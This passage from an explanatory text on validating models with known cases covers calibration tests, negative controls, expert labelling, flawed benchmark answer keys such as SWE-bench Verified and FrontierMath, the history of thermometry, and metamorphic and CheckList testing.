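Simulation-based calibration uses many planted cases instead. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, developed it for Bayesian programs. Such a program starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value is before anyone has seen the data. It combines the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, and usually returns this as a list of random draws. The test has four steps:

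1. Draw a value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate data using θ.
3. Run the program on the data and collect L draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ. This count, the rank of θ, lies between 0 and L.

The tester repeats all four steps many times and plots how often each rank occurs. If the program is correct, the planted value θ and the L draws come from the same distribution for any given data set. The planted value is then equally likely to take any rank, so all ranks should occur about equally often. With nine draws and 1,000 repetitions, each of the ten ranks should occur about 100 times, and chance alone would rarely take a count below 75 or above 125.

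The shape of the plot shows what is wrong. If the program's posteriors are too narrow, θ often falls outside the draws, and the lowest and highest ranks occur too often. If its posteriors are too wide, the middle ranks occur too often. If its draws tend to be too small, high ranks occur too often.

The usual form of the test passes a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The planted value also came from the prior, so all its ranks among those draws are equally likely. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed how to catch such a program. The tester ranks how probable each value makes the simulated data, instead of ranking the values themselves. The planted value produced those data, so it tends to fit them better than random draws from the prior do. Its rank is then high too often, and the program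 fails.

The test takes a lot of computing time because the program has to run hundreds or thousands of times. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) treats a single planted value and the full procedure as two ends of a spectrum, so a tester with a slow program can choose a test in between. The results are also averages over the whole prior, and a program that works on average may fail on the data a researcher has. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that checks the program conditional on the observed data.

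A more basic limitation is that the tester wrote the simulation. Talts and colleagues note that their test checks only the computation, not whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth. If someone had tested the care score discussed earlier on simulated patients whose bills depended only on their illness, it would have recovered their need for care very well, because the simulation left out the unequal access to care that also affects real bills. Planted cases are still useful where the tester controls everything that matters, which is why some researchers plant structures inside neural networks to test the tools used to interpret those networks.

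### A job-training experiment

A randomised experiment gives an answer about the real world without a simulation. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. Its evaluation covered about 6,600 people in ten American cities. The organisers chose at random who would get the training, so the two groups were alike on average, and the difference in their later earnings was a fair estimate of the training's effect. In the samples used by the economist Robert LaLonde, that difference was $886 for men and $851 for women.

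LaLonde realised he could use this result to test other methods. Most programmes have no randomised control group, so economists compare participants with other people and adjust statistically for the differences. In 1986 he kept the trained group, replaced the control group with people from national surveys, and applied the methods then in use. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that his estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if training had made people poorer. Tests of how well each method fitted the data did little to identify the ones that came near the experimental answer.

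The groups were very different to begin with. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed the data using only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, and compared trained men only with survey members who resembled them. Their estimates came close to the experimental one, and many researchers took this as a sign that better methods had solved the problem.

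Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with a range of modern methods. With one of the two surveys, the estimates were all positive, and several were near the experimental answer of $1,794 for this subset of men. With the other, they ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then tested the methods on earnings from 1975, where the true effect was known to be zero because the training started after that year. Every method found a large negative effect with both surveys, even after they had removed the people hardest to compare. The methods hadn't removed the differences between the groups, and those that came near $1,794 had probably been lucky. Imbens and Xu suspect that the close match gave researchers "a false sense of confidence".

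The experimental answer is also less certain than it looks. The estimate was $886 for LaLonde's men and $1,794 for the subset with earnings records from 1974. When Imbens and Xu restricted that subset to men who resembled people in the first survey, the estimate was $1,911. For men who resembled people in the second survey, it was $306, which they could not distinguish from zero. Each figure comes from a few hundred men at most and applies only to men like them, so a method's error can depend heavily on which figure the tester treats as the truth.

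An experiment also gives only average effects, so nobody can use it to check the predicted effect for one person. Imbens and Xu could only compare predicted effects for people with given characteristics. The two averages nearly matched, but the predicted effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey data.

Such answers are rare mainly because they are hard to get. The training programme took years, and its organisers had to turn people away at random. Online companies can randomise who sees an advertisement far more easily.

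### Drugs that should have no effect

Sometimes the known answer is that there is no effect. Researchers often look for a drug's side effects by comparing the medical records of people who took it with those of people who didn't. They usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs by chance if the drug has no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which should happen 5% of the time for drugs with no effect.

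In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) looked for negative controls, which in their study were drugs paired with a condition they don't cause. The two conditions were acute liver injury and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. A drug qualified if its official American label didn't mention the condition or anything related to it, a standard reference book on drug-induced disease didn't list the drug as a cause, and a literature search found no study reporting it as a cause. They found 37 such drugs for liver injury and 67 for bleeding, and had enough data to analyse 34 and 46 of them.

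Then they applied three common study designs to these null cases. The design for liver injury gave significant results for 17 of the 34 drugs, or 50%. Each of the two designs for bleeding gave significant results for 33 of the 46 drugs, or 72%. The p-values account for chance but not for systematic differences between people who take a drug and people who don't. A drug for stomach ulcers will be associated with bleeding in the records even if it prevents bleeding, because the people who take it have ulcers, which can bleed.

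The null cases also make a correction possible. Schuemie and colleagues took the logarithm of each estimated effect, which would be 0 for a drug with no effect in a perfect study. They fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the results for the null drugs. If a new drug has a log effect of y with a standard error of τ, its calibrated p-value comes from

z = (y − μ)/√(σ² + τ²)

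instead of the usual z = y/τ. The new drug now has to stand out from drugs that do nothing.

For the antidepressant sertraline, one of the designs gave odds of bleeding 2.2 times as high, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 2.5. This makes y about 0.79 and τ about 0.07, so the usual z is about 11 and the result looks highly significant. If the null drugs had, for illustration, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, the calibrated z would be about 0.7 and p about 0.48, so the result would not be significant. Schuemie and colleagues estimated from published studies that at least 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant after calibration.

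Null cases like these are easy to find, but "known" here means only that nobody has found evidence of a link. Another study, *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, used ingrown toenails as a null outcome for depression treatments because its researchers firmly believed that no such treatment causes them. That belief seems safe, but others may not be. Schuemie and his co-authors all belonged to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. In 2016 Hauben, Aronson and Ferner published evidence that this project had misclassified some of its "gold standard" negative controls. If a supposedly harmless drug does cause bleeding, its real effect enters μ and σ as though it were bias, and calibration will then hide real effects of other drugs.

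The same biases must also affect the null cases and the drug under study, and nobody can verify that they do. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the biases should be the same. Bots and colleagues also warn that calibration reduces false alarms but causes researchers to miss more real effects.

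Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested how well the correction works on planted cases in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. They simulated 50,000 patients at a time with treatment effects they chose. An extended form of calibration, which adjusts the range around an estimate, made the range contain the true effect more often under most kinds of bias, but it did not consistently move the estimate closer to the truth. The extended form also needs cases in which the treatment has an effect of known size, and these are hard to find. Even when doctors agree that a drug causes something, they seldom know how large the effect is, and it may differ between groups of patients. Researchers usually make such cases by adding extra outcomes to null cases.

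### Expert judgement

Many quantities can't be looked up, calculated from an equation or measured in an experiment, so the tester has to ask experts. Testers usually check the experts' answers by measuring how often they agree. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. With a third such doctor, the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time.

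This calculation holds only if the doctors' mistakes are unrelated. If the three doctors trained together and learned the same wrong rule, they might agree on every case and still be wrong on 10% of them, so their vote would be no more accurate than one doctor's judgment. High agreement is therefore evidence that the labels are reliable, but not that they are valid.

Many testers drop the cases on which experts disagree, which makes the remaining answers more reliable but the test easier. A model that scores 95% on X-rays that every radiologist reads the same way may do much worse on the doubtful ones, where a hospital would find help most useful. Testers can also have the experts discuss each disputed case until they agree, but the most senior or most stubborn expert may decide the answer.

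Experts sometimes disagree because the question has no single answer. Asking more people won't produce one correct label for an ImageNet picture of several objects. The tester can instead compare the model's output with the share of experts who gave each answer, for example the six doctors out of ten who would start antibiotics now. Asking experts can also reveal a problem with the official answer, as the sepsis survey did for the labelled onset times.

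Expert review is also slow and costly. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether language models can repair software. OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500 of the problems. The reviews were meant to remove faulty problems, but many remained.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A perfect model will score 90%. A model that gives the same answer as the key every time will score 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. A third model that is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are independent of the key's, will score about 82%. The test therefore ranks a flawed model above a perfect one and scores two equally accurate models about 18 points apart.

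A model can come to share the mistakes in an answer key if the people who made the key and the people who labelled the training data worked in the same way, or if the key was in the training data. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found many errors in the key and evidence that the key had been in training data.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real open-source program and a description of a fault in it. The model writes a repair without seeing the tests used to check it, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them (about 82).

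In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem's tests required a new function named "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

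If none of the 82 flawed problems were solvable from the description, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6% on the 500. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the leading models were already near that limit. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details about that parameter from the software's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

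The audit provides less evidence about the opposite error, tests that accept bad repairs. OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had often failed, where tests that reject good repairs would be found. Tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be among the other 362 problems, where the model passed. Checking an answer key only where it disagrees with a model tends to raise the model's score, because mistakes shared by the key and the model stay hidden.

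OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

FrontierMath had similar trouble even though mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs this collection of hard mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review assisted by AI models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected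 and 12 were removed, so 42% were affected and 338 remained.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores went up after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. As with ImageNet, the old scores were a better guide to the order of the models than to how well they did. One would expect this if most of the errors lowered every model's score. If some models had learned the faulty answers, the order might have changed too.

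### Checking the first thermometer

Epoch AI used AI models to help correct a test of AI models, which looks circular. The makers of the first thermometers had a similar problem, since they had no thermometer to check theirs against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they dealt with it.

A thermometer needs fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but checking that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer. People started with instruments that had no numbers and could only show whether something was hotter or colder than before. These were good enough to reveal a fault in the standard that was meant to improve them. The liquid in them didn't return to quite the same mark each time they were put in boiling water, because the boiling point varies with the air pressure, the vessel and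 the air dissolved in the water. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended that instrument makers use the steam above the water instead, because its temperature was steadier.

The marks between the fixed points were harder to place. If a mercury thermometer reads halfway between freezing and boiling, the temperature is halfway only if mercury expands evenly, and alcohol and mercury thermometers that agree at both ends disagree in between. Jean-André de Luc, an 18th-century Genevan scientist, made test cases with known answers by mixing equal amounts of water at the two fixed points, assuming the mixture's temperature would be exactly halfway. Mercury's readings came closer to halfway than those of the other liquids he tried. But his assumption holds only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and he couldn't verify that without a thermometer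 he already trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a known answer. If a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same place. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air agreed closely, even when he changed the density of the air. This proved that some of the mercury thermometers were wrong, though the air thermometers could have agreed and still been wrong. The same reasoning applies to the 50 copies of an image classifier that gave different results on pixelated pictures. If two copies label a picture differently, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right label.

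Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This worked for temperature because several lines of evidence came to agree over two centuries. It may not work for every quantity, and a tester who starts from a poor proxy could keep refining the measurement of that proxy indefinitely without measuring the intended quantity.

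Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, is more pessimistic. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. Collins interviewed many of them and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that physicists could not settle the dispute from the results alone. They could test a detector only by checking whether it found the waves that were there, and they needed a working detector to know which waves those were. He called this the experimenter's regress. In his view, scientists escape it only by reaching a social agreement about who is competent. The regress doesn't arise where success is obvious. Collins had also studied people building a type of powerful laser, who knew theirs worked when it could burn concrete.

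Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in the 1990s that the gravitational-wave researchers had better reasons than Collins allowed. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked whether they could detect the pulses. Weber's method of analysis was worse at finding them than his critics' method. Weber had also reported that his detector and another laboratory's had registered signals at the same moments, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the two recordings were made more than four hours apart. His method had found matches between unrelated recordings, so it failed on a null case.

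Weber's answer to the first point, which Collins considered important, was that a pulse made in the laboratory might differ in shape from a real gravitational wave, so a method that is bad at finding such pulses could still be good at finding real waves. This is a fair objection to any planted case, and testing more pulses of the same shape would not answer it. But his critics had also analysed their own data with his method and still found nothing. Nor does the objection help Weber with the time-zone mistake, which doesn't depend on any assumption about the shape of a wave. So Collins is right that no single known case settles whether an instrument works, but Franklin's examples show that cases with different weaknesses can together make one side's position very hard to defend.

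Physicists went on planting signals in later detectors. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. They learned the signal was false only in March 2011, when someone opened a sealed envelope.

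## How is a test with known cases designed?

A known case is useful only if the model's output on it depends on what the model computes. In the scanner example, only the images where scanner and illness disagreed could do this. Most of the work of designing a test goes into finding cases on which different models would disagree. The steps are:

1. State the intended reading as a claim that could be false.
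2. List the rival readings, which are other quantities the model might be computing that would also explain its good scores.
3. Choose cases on which the readings predict different outputs.
4. Decide how large an error counts as a miss.
5. Keep the cases out of training.
6. Run the model on them.
7. Find out why each miss happened.

### Matching the cases to the claim

Suppose a company services office printers. Its model takes the text of a fault report and returns a number, which the planners treat as the minutes the repair will take. A test could disprove the claim that this number is the working time to within 10 minutes, whereas almost any output would fit the claim that it "reflects how serious the fault is".

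The parts of that claim need different cases. To test whether the model ranks repairs correctly by length, two faults with different repair times are enough, such as 30 and 120 minutes. The model passes if it gives the longer repair the higher number, even if the numbers are 40 and 41.

A null case checks whether the model returns 0 when the correct answer is 0. For example, a customer might report a hum that every printer of that type makes, so the correct repair time is 0. A model that returned 0 for every report would also pass, so the test needs at least one other case with a nonzero answer.

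Two cases with known repair times test the unit. The outputs for the 30-minute and 120-minute faults should be 90 apart, and if they are 1.5 apart, the model is probably giving hours. These two cases can't show whether equal steps in repair time produce equal steps in output, because a straight line passes through any two points. Testing that requires another case between them. A 60-minute fault is a third of the way from 30 to 120, so its output should be a third of the way between the other two outputs. If the model returns 30, 100 and 120 for the three faults, the middle output is wrong even though the other two are right. De Luc tested thermometers in the same way by mixing hot and cold water.

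The company can obtain these known times by planting faults in spare printers and timing several technicians on each.

### Eight fault reports

Technicians tend to write more about difficult faults, so the model could predict the company's recorded repair times fairly well from the length of the report. Suppose repairs with 50-word reports took 20 minutes on average, and repairs with 400-word reports took 90. A model that used only length would predict those averages.

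The tester takes four faults with known repair times of 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes and describes each one twice, once in 50 words and once in 400. The third and fourth columns of the table show the outputs expected under each reading, and the last column shows the outputs of an imaginary model.

| Repair time (minutes) | Words in report | Predicted if the output is repair time | Predicted if the output follows length | Model's output |
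|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 30 | 400 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 400 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| 120 | 50 | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| 120 | 400 | 120 | 90 | 105 |

Some cases distinguish the two readings better than others. The readings are 100 minutes apart for the 120-minute fault in 50 words, but only 10 minutes apart for the 30-minute fault in 50 words. An output of 25 in the 30-minute case would fit both readings.

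Every fault needs cases of both lengths, because a partial fix can replace one shortcut with its opposite. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this in RewardBench, a public test for models that score answers. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. To stop models from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, RewardBench's makers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of the pairs.

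The tester must fix the tolerance before seeing any outputs, since otherwise it is easy to widen it until the model passes. Ten minutes might be reasonable if an error of that size would not change the planners' schedule. The number of attempts matters as well. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, consider a method that finds nothing real but still gives a convincing result with probability γ. If a researcher tries m independent analyses and reports the best, the probability of a convincing result is

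1 − (1 − γ)^m.

With γ = 1/50 and m = 20, this is about 33%.

Test cases can influence a model even when they are left out of the training file. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, points out that test data in effect become part of development once a test result affects a development decision. If the company adjusts its model after seeing these eight outputs, it needs new faults for the next test.

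### Diagnosing a mixed result

Neither reading explains the outputs in the last column. Only two of them, 10 and 25, are within 10 minutes of the true repair time. Both are also within 10 minutes of the length prediction, so they don't favour either reading.

Comparing reports of the same length shows how repair time affects the output. Among the 50-word reports, increasing repair time from 0 to 120 minutes raises the output from 10 to 70 minutes, which is half a minute for each minute of repair. The 400-word reports give the same rate. Comparing reports of the same fault shows the effect of length: 350 extra words always add 35 minutes. Each output is the average of the two predictions, so the model is using both the fault and the length.

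The model puts the faults in the right order among short reports and among long ones. Its estimate rises by half a minute for each extra minute of repair, when it should rise by a full minute. It also estimates 45 minutes for a long report of a fault that needs no repair, and it ranks a 30-minute fault in a long report (60) above a 60-minute fault in a short one (40). Planners could therefore use it to rank reports of similar length, but not to schedule a technician's day.

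The tester still has to find out why this happened. The model may respond to the number of words, or to something more common in longer reports, such as the names of printer parts. The tester can check by writing 400-word reports in which the extra text is about the customer's office. If the output falls to its level for the short report, the extra part names were probably the cause. A mismatch can also come from a mistake in the known answer. If the printer that the technicians worked on for the 120-minute fault was unusually stiff to open, 120 minutes may be too high for that fault in general.

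### When should the output stay the same?

The table contains two kinds of comparison. When only the length of the report changes, the output should stay the same. When the fault changes, the output should change too. Chen and colleagues turn these requirements into two probabilities for models that judge text, and the same definitions work for other models. Let f(x) be the output for an input x, and let T be an edit that turns x into T(x). An edit is irrelevant if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and relevant if it changes it. Then

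invariance: S = P(f(T(x)) = f(x)) for a randomly chosen x and irrelevant edit T,

construct sensitivity: R = P(f(T(x)) ≠ f(x)) for a randomly chosen x and relevant edit T.

For a numerical output, the tester can count a change as real only if it exceeds the tolerance. In the printer example, the irrelevant edits lengthen a report from 50 to 400 words, and the relevant edits replace a fault with the next longer one. With a tolerance of 10 minutes, four possible models have these values:

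| Model | Invariance S | Construct sensitivity R |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the repair time | 1 | 1 |
| Returns 60 for every report | 1 | 0 |
| Follows length alone | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the mixed result above | 0 | 1 |

The model that always returns 60 has perfect invariance, like the thermometer stuck at 37.0 °C, and testing it with more irrelevant edits would never reveal the problem. High sensitivity isn't enough on its own either, because a model whose output changes after every edit, relevant or not, has R = 1 and S = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that neither value limits the other, so a tester has to measure both. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.5 both for a model that never changes its output and for one that always does, so the average can't replace the separate values.

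The mixed model is much more useful than a model that changes its output after every edit, but both have the same pair of values. R measures only whether the output changed, not whether it changed in the right direction or by the right amount. The pair also depends heavily on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 40 minutes instead of 10, none of the mixed model's changes counts as real, so S becomes 1 and R becomes 0. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the sensitivity of different judges only at the same level of invariance.

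The test's designer also has to decide which edits are irrelevant, which depends on what the model's number is meant to measure. Changing formal wording to casual wording is irrelevant if the number should measure whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but relevant if it should measure tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine its relevance, since replacing "some" with "all" can change a claim more than rewriting a paragraph.

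Chen and colleagues left the decision to people because a language model might have the same blind spots as the models being tested. Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences, and the researchers decided in advance to keep only types of edit on which the annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. They dropped two types that made sentences longer, on which agreement was 69% and 40%.

Part of the trouble was that the program writing the edits had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. For 67% of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Rewording the program's instructions three times did not stop it from adding such phrases, but an automatic filter for them reduced the figure to 11%. Even then, the annotators disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. The 400-word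 printer reports need the same care, because extra text mentioning that a technician has already replaced two parts may change the repair time that a sensible reader would expect.

### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers used this idea long before anyone applied it to language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to test programs whose correct outputs are too hard to work out. For example, a program might report that the shortest route between two places in a large road network is 34 kilometres long. This is hard to check directly, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If every road runs both ways, the distance should stay the same, so a different answer proves that the program has a mistake. The tester can also pick a place on the reported route and run the program from the start to that place, then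 from that place to the destination. The two distances should add up to 34 kilometres.

These checks can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A program that returned a distance of zero for every pair of places would pass both, so at least one route of known length is still necessary.

The same paper recommends using each successful test to design the next one. Suppose a program searches the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, but skips a number whenever it moves to the upper half. A search for 25 correctly returns sixth place. Searching for its neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the mistake, because the program can't find either.

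*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted these ideas for models that process language. Its method, CheckList, is a grid with abilities, such as handling negation or names, as rows and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output, and a directional expectation test makes one that should move the output in a particular direction. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment score more positive. A directional test can reveal that a model responds to the right edit in the wrong direction, which R alone would not show.

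Researchers tried CheckList in 2019 on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rated the sentiment of a text. For invariance tests, they counted a failure when the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Swapping one place name for another caused failures in 7% of cases for Microsoft's service, 21% for Google's and 15% for Amazon's. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three services failed at least 90% of the time.

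Those services are long out of date, but the gap between CheckList and held-out testing is still instructive. The researchers also tested BERT after training it on film reviews. It was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained negation but failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end. Real reviews contain many other clues to the writer's opinion, so the held-out score was a poor measure of how BERT handled negation.

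Another task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping the order of the questions, like swapping the ends of a route, should not change the answer. RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, changed its answer in only 2.2% of these cases. But it failed every test that asked whether questions such as "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?" mean the same thing.

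CheckList also makes it easier to list what could go wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues split 18 people into three equal groups and gave them two hours to test a model. People without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as at least moderately severe. Those given a list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given tools for generating sentences found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the list. An experienced team at Microsoft also found many previously unknown bugs in its own service in about five hours. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

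### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In a 2024 null-case study, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the predictions were surprisingly accurate.

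According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the networks had used differences such as the type of X-ray machine and the clinic that took the image. The researchers ruled out "mere chance" and did not conclude that diet is visible in the knee. In a separate paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied between clinics, so recognising the clinic could help a model predict those outcomes. Eating habits probably vary between clinics too.

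These may not be perfect null cases, because diet affects body weight and weight affects knees. But the networks also learned to predict the year of the X-ray, which weakens this objection. Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little success, because a network that could no longer use one would learn another it had previously ignored. A test that checks only for the shortcut developers have just removed may therefore lead them to believe, wrongly, that the network no longer uses shortcuts.

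Another way to make a null case is to cover the part of an image that contains the answer. If a model still diagnoses lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth*, a study of this method, found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no such signs in the accuracy scores for eye photographs of glaucoma patients, but the researchers warned that shortcuts can be hidden. For example, a model may use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye, and covering other parts would not expose that.

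A null case also needs the right baseline, which is not always zero. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model has learned a rule from invented training text. For example, the text might contain additions whose answers are all 18 too high, and the tester then asks the model for additions that were not in the text. Because the model could get some answers right by luck, the toolkit pairs the rule with a control text in which each answer is too high by a different random amount, between 1 and 18. Nobody can infer the missing answers from the control text, so the model's success rate on them measures how often it can be right through luck and memory. The tester compares the success rate for the real rule with this baseline.

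Accidental agreement between readings can also spoil a test. In one of the manual's rules, the amount to add depends on which of the two numbers comes first. If the rule added nothing when the numbers were equal, a model doing ordinary addition would get those cases right without having learned the rule, so the designers made the rule change those answers as well.

Null cases, where there should be no effect, are most informative alongside cases where the effect is certain. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, plans to check that its analysis recovers well-established medical relationships and finds none in unrelated pairs. An analysis that never found a relationship would pass only the checks on unrelated pairs.

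### Cheap first checks

Some checks are quick enough to be worth running before designing any special cases. *Sanity Checks* (Duvenaud, 2013) lists several, along with the faults they tend to reveal. The middle column below adds the result one would hope to see.

| Check | Hoped-for result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score random guesses | About chance | A bug in the scoring code |
| Always give the average or most common answer | Clearly worse than the model | A task that is too easy |
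| Copy the answer of the most similar training case | No suspiciously high score | Overlap between training and test data |
| Use a dataset that is trivial to predict | Nearly perfect | A major bug in the method |
| Use a dataset with no signal | About chance | A bug in the scoring code |
| Shift and rescale the data | The same performance | A bug in the model's code |

The stuck thermometer shows why the second check is useful, because it in effect gave everyone the most common answer. Duvenaud also describes a published study of how prawns move in groups. Its code contained a line meant to thin out the measurements within each of 102 experiments, but the line instead threw away half of the experiments every time it ran, until only one was left. The researchers later corrected and republished the work.

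A related check is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole analysis. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the inputs, performance should fall to about chance. If it stays clearly higher, *Model validation in machine learning* advises looking for duplicate records, related records on both sides of the split, and preparation steps that used the test data. The shuffle has to come before feature selection, because otherwise the check would miss a leak at that stage.

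Passing this check doesn't rule out a shortcut, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the scanner and the illness. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) gives an example with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Zare tested five networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of recordings. The networks' internal features identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the average fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, which is about chance. The evaluation passed the shuffling check even though the features contained a clue that a diagnostic model could use as a shortcut.

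The five networks had to distinguish healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, using 1,187 Korean recordings. Their average AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, while a method using simple measurements of the signal reached 0.73. In a separate comparison, Zare replaced everything one of the networks had learned with random numbers, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.67. On another task, detecting seizures, the same network scored higher with its training (0.79) than without it (0.69). It scored about 5 percentage points higher than a simpler method, but the 95% range for that difference included zero.

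Someone should also look at the data and outputs directly. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter suggests spending an hour or two on this and being suspicious of results that look too good. When a student's simple model scored 100% on a difficult task, Reiter suspected that the test answers had leaked into its training data. In another case, a bug in the code that prepared outputs for evaluation gave two systems identical scores.

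## What does passing or failing prove?

A correct answer on a known case supports the intended interpretation of a model's numbers only if the answer was more likely under that interpretation than under a rival one. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one interpretation divided by its probability under another.

### Weighing two readings

In the scanner example, a model that only recognises the scanner is right on 95% of the hospital's X-rays. Suppose a model that examines the lungs would be right 90% of the time on every kind of image, and a tester doesn't know which of the two a new model is. A correct answer on a randomly drawn X-ray from the hospital is then slight evidence that the new model only recognises the scanner, because such a model is right more often on these X-rays.

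On an image where the scanner and the illness point to different answers, the lung model still has a 0.90 chance of being correct. The scanner model should be wrong, but the tester might allow it a 0.05 chance of being right by luck. One correct answer therefore favours the lung model by a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. Three correct answers on independent images favour it by 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832 to 1. A wrong answer would favour the scanner model by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1.

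Random images are far less informative. If the model gets 90 of 100 random images right, the ratio is

(0.90/0.95)⁹⁰ × (0.10/0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 8.

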